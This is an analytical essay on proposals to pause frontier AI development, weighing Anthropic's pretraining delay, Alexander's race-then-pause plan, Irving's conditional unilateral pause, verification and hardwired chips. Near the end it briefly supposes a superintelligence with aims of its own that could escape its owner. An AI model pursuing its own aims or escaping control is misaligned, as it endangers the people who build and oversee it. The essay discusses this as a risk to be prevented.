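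EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of Anthropic's research, and that the company has moved some technical staff to work on safeguards. Lotz reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. It is meant to slow the cycle in which each AI system helps build a better one.

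The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, about 5 to 7% of the delay itself (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this postponement. It is short largely because Anthropic's other research continues.

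By the same model, the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If that requirement began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model, which is a generous assumption, it would postpone the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they depend on a forecast of how fast AI can improve itself.

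Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He and Lifland could both be right, because Anthropic might lose much of its lead over OpenAI and still hardly change when somebody builds dangerous AI.

A reader on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was going to move its computing power to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a large deception. Evaluators working inside the company could settle the question, which is a good reason to have let them in. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. They had been trading for less than two weeks and many things could have moved the price, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster.

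### Alexander's fallback plan

Scott Alexander calls the agreed pause that he would like best Plan A, and the fallback, if governments won't agree to it, Plan C. In the version of Plan C that Vitalik Buterin sets out, it has four steps:

1. Companies that take alignment seriously race now, and widen their lead over the others as far as they can.
2. Just before AI becomes superintelligent in a dangerous way, the leading companies pause together. If only one of the careful companies is in front, it pauses alone.
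3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it "at the last possible moment" before the less careful companies overtake them.

Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He writes that the Race to the Top does not mean this.

Alexander opposes SURA, the call for those who understand the danger to stop immediately whatever their rivals do, because he thinks it would wreck this plan. If the careful companies have closed their training programmes, they will have no lead to use when it matters. Mowshowitz also reports Alexander's more general point that the two plans need different preparations. Plan A needs public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C needs companies whose staff care about alignment. Work on Plan A can damage Plan C, and the world might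 then get neither.

The reason for saving the pause until the end is similar to Amodei's reason for rejecting one in 2023. Researchers can learn more about a dangerous AI from a model that is nearly as capable. But the third step can last only as long as the lead. Amodei estimates that American companies are a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If a careless American company is three months behind, the careful ones can pause for three months, or for six to twelve if every American company joins. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two, and Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slower progress. On either view, the plan could run out of time even if each step went well.

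The first step may also leave less time for the third. If rivals copy the leader's discoveries, a faster leader also brings careless companies to the danger point sooner.

The second step may be the hardest. The companies have to recognise the danger point before they pass it, and then trust one another when each has the most to gain by breaking the agreement. A company about to build superintelligence may not expect the others to get a chance to retaliate. Alexander acknowledges some risk that the careful companies will fail to pause.

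### Buterin's charge and Alexander's answers

Buterin compares Plan C with a post by an American technology entrepreneur that he considers openly domineering and jingoistic. He writes that Alexander's plan is far more thoughtful in tone but rests on basically the same argument: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good people, and so we should build it first.

Buterin uses one of Alexander's own essays to argue against him. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right. He called violence a symmetric weapon because it works equally well for good and bad people, and argued that people who rely on symmetric weapons can win only by coincidence. Buterin thinks racing to build AI is a symmetric weapon, and that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. If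 every group that was sure of its own goodness raced, the result would be the race that Alexander says he wants to avoid.

Buterin's objection is a good reason to distrust the companies' opinions of themselves, but it doesn't show that they are all equally dangerous. One company may be more careful than another, just as Britain was better than Nazi Germany. Outsiders could find evidence of such a difference if evaluators worked inside every company and published what they found.

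In his reply, which Pace quotes, Alexander insists that he supports bargaining. If a pause by everyone is impossible, his second choice is a pause that the most careful companies arrange among themselves. But he never suggested, he writes, that when bargaining fails people should press the better side to surrender. He offers four comparisons:

- He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils in American politics, and would not ask good citizens to stop voting for them.
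- He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender, Ukrainian soldiers to desert, or arms makers to stop supplying it.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think any country should scrap all of its own while its enemies keep theirs.
- He thinks Twitter is terrible, but if honest people left it, bad people would dominate public debate.

Alexander admits that none of the comparisons is perfect. They share a weakness, because in each one the better side's success is unlikely to cause a disaster. Ukraine's army would not wipe out humanity by winning, but a careful AI company might if its alignment research failed.

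Pace replaces them with cases in which both sides are dangerous. In one, the Mexican government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it. A group of citizens responds by arming to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels afterwards and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it stops one of these armies, should reward the other. In another case, a safety company starts building a doomsday device on the grounds that a competitor is building one and its own people are more upstanding.

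The Mexican example puts the reader in the position of a government that can arrest both sides. Such a government should stop both, which is close to Alexander's Plan A, but he is asking what to do if no such authority steps in. Pace's second example is closer to an employee's situation. Whether the employee should stay depends on how much safer the company really is, and on whether its presence in the race makes the competitor go faster.

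Roger Dearnaley, another LessWrong reader, illustrated Anthropic's reasoning with numbers. Suppose things go well 80% of the time if the careful company builds powerful AI first, but only 60% of the time if somebody else does. If the careful company drops out and the others carry on, the chance of a good outcome falls by 20 percentage points.

Alexander's calculation leaves out the possibility that rivals follow a company that stops. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a good outcome rises to 95% if everyone stops. Stopping first is then better if the others are more than 57% likely to follow. If the careful company's chance of success is 65%, only five points better than its rivals', stopping is better if they are more than 14% likely to follow. Alexander can defend racing if the careful companies are much safer than the rest and the rest are unlikely to follow. Someone who thinks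 the companies are almost equally dangerous should be willing to try stopping even if the others probably won't follow.

### Irving's conditional pause

A company that stops can start again if circumstances change. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argues in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. In the version Irving defends, a frontier company such as OpenAI or Anthropic announces that it has stopped research on making models more capable. It might stop only its large training runs, or small-scale research on capabilities as well.

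The company can define the pause to fit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits every company. It says it would like to work with other companies and countries to strengthen the definition over time. Meanwhile, it moves its staff to alignment and improving its products, so they keep their jobs and the company keeps earning money. If its pause doesn't lead others to pause, the company resumes training.

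Irving's plan answers much of Alexander's case. Alexander defined SURA as a demand to stop with no plan for what happens if the race continues. Under Irving's plan, the careful researchers would stay together and the company could rejoin the race. The plan also resembles Osgood's for the superpowers, in that one side moves first but keeps the means to protect itself.

How much a company or country loses by stopping alone depends on how long it stops and how large its lead is. A company that is three months ahead could stop for six weeks and still be about six weeks ahead, if its rival did not speed up. After three months the lead would be gone. Six weeks is little time for a rival's directors to meet, argue and change a plan that has cost billions of dollars, so a company with a small lead may have to resume before it learns whether its example worked.

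A company could promise to pause only if the others do, which might seem safer than stopping alone. Irving argues that companies would not necessarily find this easier to accept, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, and companies rarely do that. He is probably right, but his own plan only postpones the problem. A company that has paused must still decide whether a rival's vague announcement, or a few quiet weeks, means that the rival has paused too.

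### How rivals respond to one company's restraint

When a careful company slows down, its rival might slow down too because it no longer fears defeat, or speed up because it can now win. A simple contest with invented numbers shows how both can happen. Two companies compete for a prize worth 100. Each company's chance of winning is its share of their combined speed, and each unit of speed costs 1. The table gives the rival's most profitable speed for several speeds of the careful company.

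| Careful company's speed | Rival's best speed | Combined speed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 49 | 21 | 70 |
| 36 | 24 | 60 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 9 | 21 | 30 |
| 4 | 16 | 20 |

When the careful company is well ahead and slows from 49 to 25, the rival speeds up because it now has a real chance of winning. When the careful company slows further, the rival slows too, because it can win with less effort. For example, a rival at speed 21 wins 70% of the time against a careful company at speed 9. The combined speed falls in every row, so the rival's reaction never cancels the benefit.

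The benefit of stopping alone shrinks as the number of companies grows. With five equal competitors in the same contest, each goes at a speed of 16, for a combined speed of 80. If one leaves, the other four speed up to 18.75 each, for a combined speed of 75. If the danger depends on the combined speed, the company's exit reduces it by only about 6%, even though the company made up a fifth of the race.

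These hypothetical companies care only about the prize and the cost. Real companies may also fear an accident, in which case a competitor's slowdown gives them a chance to be as careful as they already wanted to be. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all endorsed Amodei's call for slower progress in September, which suggests that at least some of them would like such a chance, though endorsing an essay did not commit them to slowing down. A company that stopped would make a stronger impression if it had been the leader, because its rivals could not dismiss the halt as an excuse for falling behind.

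### When a country pauses alone

A government can stop every company in its territory, so a national pause removes the domestic competition that makes it hard for one company to stop, but foreign competitors remain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between two countries, one of which is ahead. In the model, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if only the leader pauses for 12 months, and 27% if both pause, so the leader gets almost all the benefit of an agreement by pausing alone.

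Those figures depend on the assumption that once the leading country has a safe superintelligence, the other country's AI can no longer cause a catastrophe, perhaps because the first system can defend against it. Only the leader's care then matters, and the leader can take more care without the other country's cooperation. Without this assumption, the benefit of pausing alone almost disappears, because the second country still builds its own system without taking any more care.

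A pause by the leading country lowers the risk of catastrophe much less if a rival's system can also cause one. Suppose each country's system independently has an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a pause cuts the leader's to 29%. If only the first system can cause the catastrophe, the pause lowers the risk from 80% to 29%. If either system can, the risk falls only from 96% to 86%.

Whether the assumption is true is one of the largest unknowns in the dispute. A safe AI might find and repair the weaknesses that a dangerous one would exploit. Amodei expects well-built systems to be among the best defenses against badly built ones. But a defender has to protect everything, and Joy's worry about shields against self-replicating machines applies here too. An AI strong enough to prevent every other country from building a dangerous one would terrify those countries.

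The leader must also still be ahead when the pause ends. Amodei estimates that America's lead over China is at most twelve months, so a pause of that length would erase it.

### Pausing first and then negotiating

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project do not think America can make AI safe by slowing down alone, because they expect safety to take many years and America's lead is far shorter. If they are right, any plan that leaves China out must fail. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and says little about international coordination. If he is right that a year or two would be enough, a domestic slowdown might provide a good part of that time.

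The AI Futures Project still wants the United States to pause AI research first, as soon as possible, to buy some time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, the United States would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, while trying to slow China down by other means.

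This is Irving's conditional pause applied to a country, and it fails most badly if the other side only pretends to be interested. A government that wanted to catch up could keep the talks going while its laboratories worked. In 1961, the Soviet Union prepared new nuclear tests while its diplomats were negotiating in Geneva. The United States would need a deadline or a way to see what Chinese companies were doing.

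Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how it would respond to an American pause. Sakharov thought Stalin would have taken American restraint over the hydrogen bomb for a trick or stupidity. But Stalin had no reason to fear losing control of his own hydrogen bomb. If China's leaders came to believe that an AI they could not control would ruin them too, they would have a selfish reason to stop. An American pause might be better evidence of that danger than American speeches, since a country rarely gives up a lead in a technology it considers harmless. The two governments have at least begun to talk, and Amodei's November essay welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

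Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about what to limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Lifland would cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei's approach requires judging whether safety has kept up, and Lifland thinks disputes over such judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. Inspectors can check computing power more easily, so a cap is better suited to an agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

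### Making restraint credible

A rival has to believe that a pause is real before it can reciprocate. The KGB told Soviet scientists that the Americans were still making germ weapons after Nixon had stopped, and a converted weapons laboratory looked much like a working one. An AI pause would be similarly hard to verify. Many of the chips used to answer customers' questions can also train a new model, so a busy data centre is weak evidence of whether training has stopped.

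A government can make its restraint more believable by announcing exactly what it will stop and when, letting outsiders inspect, and giving up something it would need to cheat. The last of these persuades a suspicious rival most, but it also leaves the country most exposed if the rival doesn't stop. Patell and Guest propose that the United States show it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states. This would be hard to verify, because inspectors who can count chips still can't check what a future president will want to do with an AI that already exists. The assurance would have to rest on things other states can see in advance, such as limits on which military systems the AI could control and on who could remove those limits.

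*Is a "Hardwired Pause" of AI Possible?* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a physical solution proposed in a report from the Working Group on AI Pause Feasibility, led by the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, both at Berkeley. Under a hardwired pause, factories would stop making chips that can train advanced models and instead make chips that can run approved models quickly but are of no practical use for training new ones, even if stolen. Governments would also phase out most or all of the older chips.

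The report concludes that a pause of at least ten years is feasible if world leaders would prefer to pause as long as they could be confident that others were pausing too, or that they would catch cheats in reasonable time. Leaders in that position are playing a stag hunt, in which each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. The chips would not help with a leader who wanted to win the race even if everyone else had stopped. They also couldn't make a pause safe straight away, because removing the old chips would take time. Weinberg, a philosopher who had doubted that anyone could solve this problem, presents the report as a challenge to that view.

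A country couldn't achieve this alone. But a country that designs many of the world's most advanced chips, as the United States does, could start making the restricted kind for its own data centres. Rivals could examine the hardware, and the country would need years to undo the change.

### How far the weapons cases apply

The United States could renounce germ weapons because it had nuclear ones. If it paused AI development, its nuclear weapons would presumably still deter an invasion. They might do little against an enemy that used AI to break into computer networks without admitting it, or that grew much richer. A company has no equivalent protection for its business if it stops improving its models and its customers leave.

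The American armed forces lost very little when Nixon gave up germ weapons, because they had no use for them. Drug makers could keep their products out of executions partly because they earned so little from those sales. AI is useful to almost everyone, and the companies that build it make money from it, so Nixon's decision is a poor guide to how willing governments and companies will be to stop.

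A company that pauses can restart far more easily than Ukraine could have rebuilt a nuclear arsenal, as long as the company keeps its staff and computers. York thought America could have waited to build the hydrogen bomb because it had plenty of atomic bombs, so falling a few months behind would hardly have mattered. A few months might matter much more with AI, because if each system speeds up the building of the next, a rival that gets ahead could keep increasing its lead. Nobody has seen this process run to its end, so nobody knows whether a company that stopped for three months would fall three months behind or never catch up.

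A superintelligence could also endanger its owner in a way that a hydrogen bomb in storage can't, because it could have aims of its own. The nearest precedent is the anthrax that escaped from the Soviet plant at Sverdlovsk and killed Soviet citizens, though anthrax can't try to escape. Alexander's comparison with nuclear disarmament is therefore weakest for people who think alignment is likely to fail. For them, a country that builds superintelligence to protect itself from an enemy's superintelligence adds a second threat to its own survival.

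Secrets leak from the leader to its rivals in both weapons research and AI. Soviet germ research after 1972 followed lines that the Americans had already explored, and the leader in AI may also be showing others the way. A thief who copies an AI model's weights needs only computers to run it, while a spy who stole a bomb design still needed factories and uranium. Anthropic's delay was partly meant to give it time to guard against such theft. A company that paused without improving its security could lose its lead through theft as well as through competitors' own work.

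Other countries could detect nuclear tests in the atmosphere much more easily than tests underground. Large training runs are more like atmospheric tests, since they need enormous numbers of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. Small experiments that make AI more efficient are more like underground tests, because a few researchers could run them in an ordinary-looking data centre. Irving's company would have to choose between pausing large training runs and pausing all capabilities research. Outsiders could check the first kind of pause fairly well, while the second would slow AI more but rivals would largely have to take it on trust.
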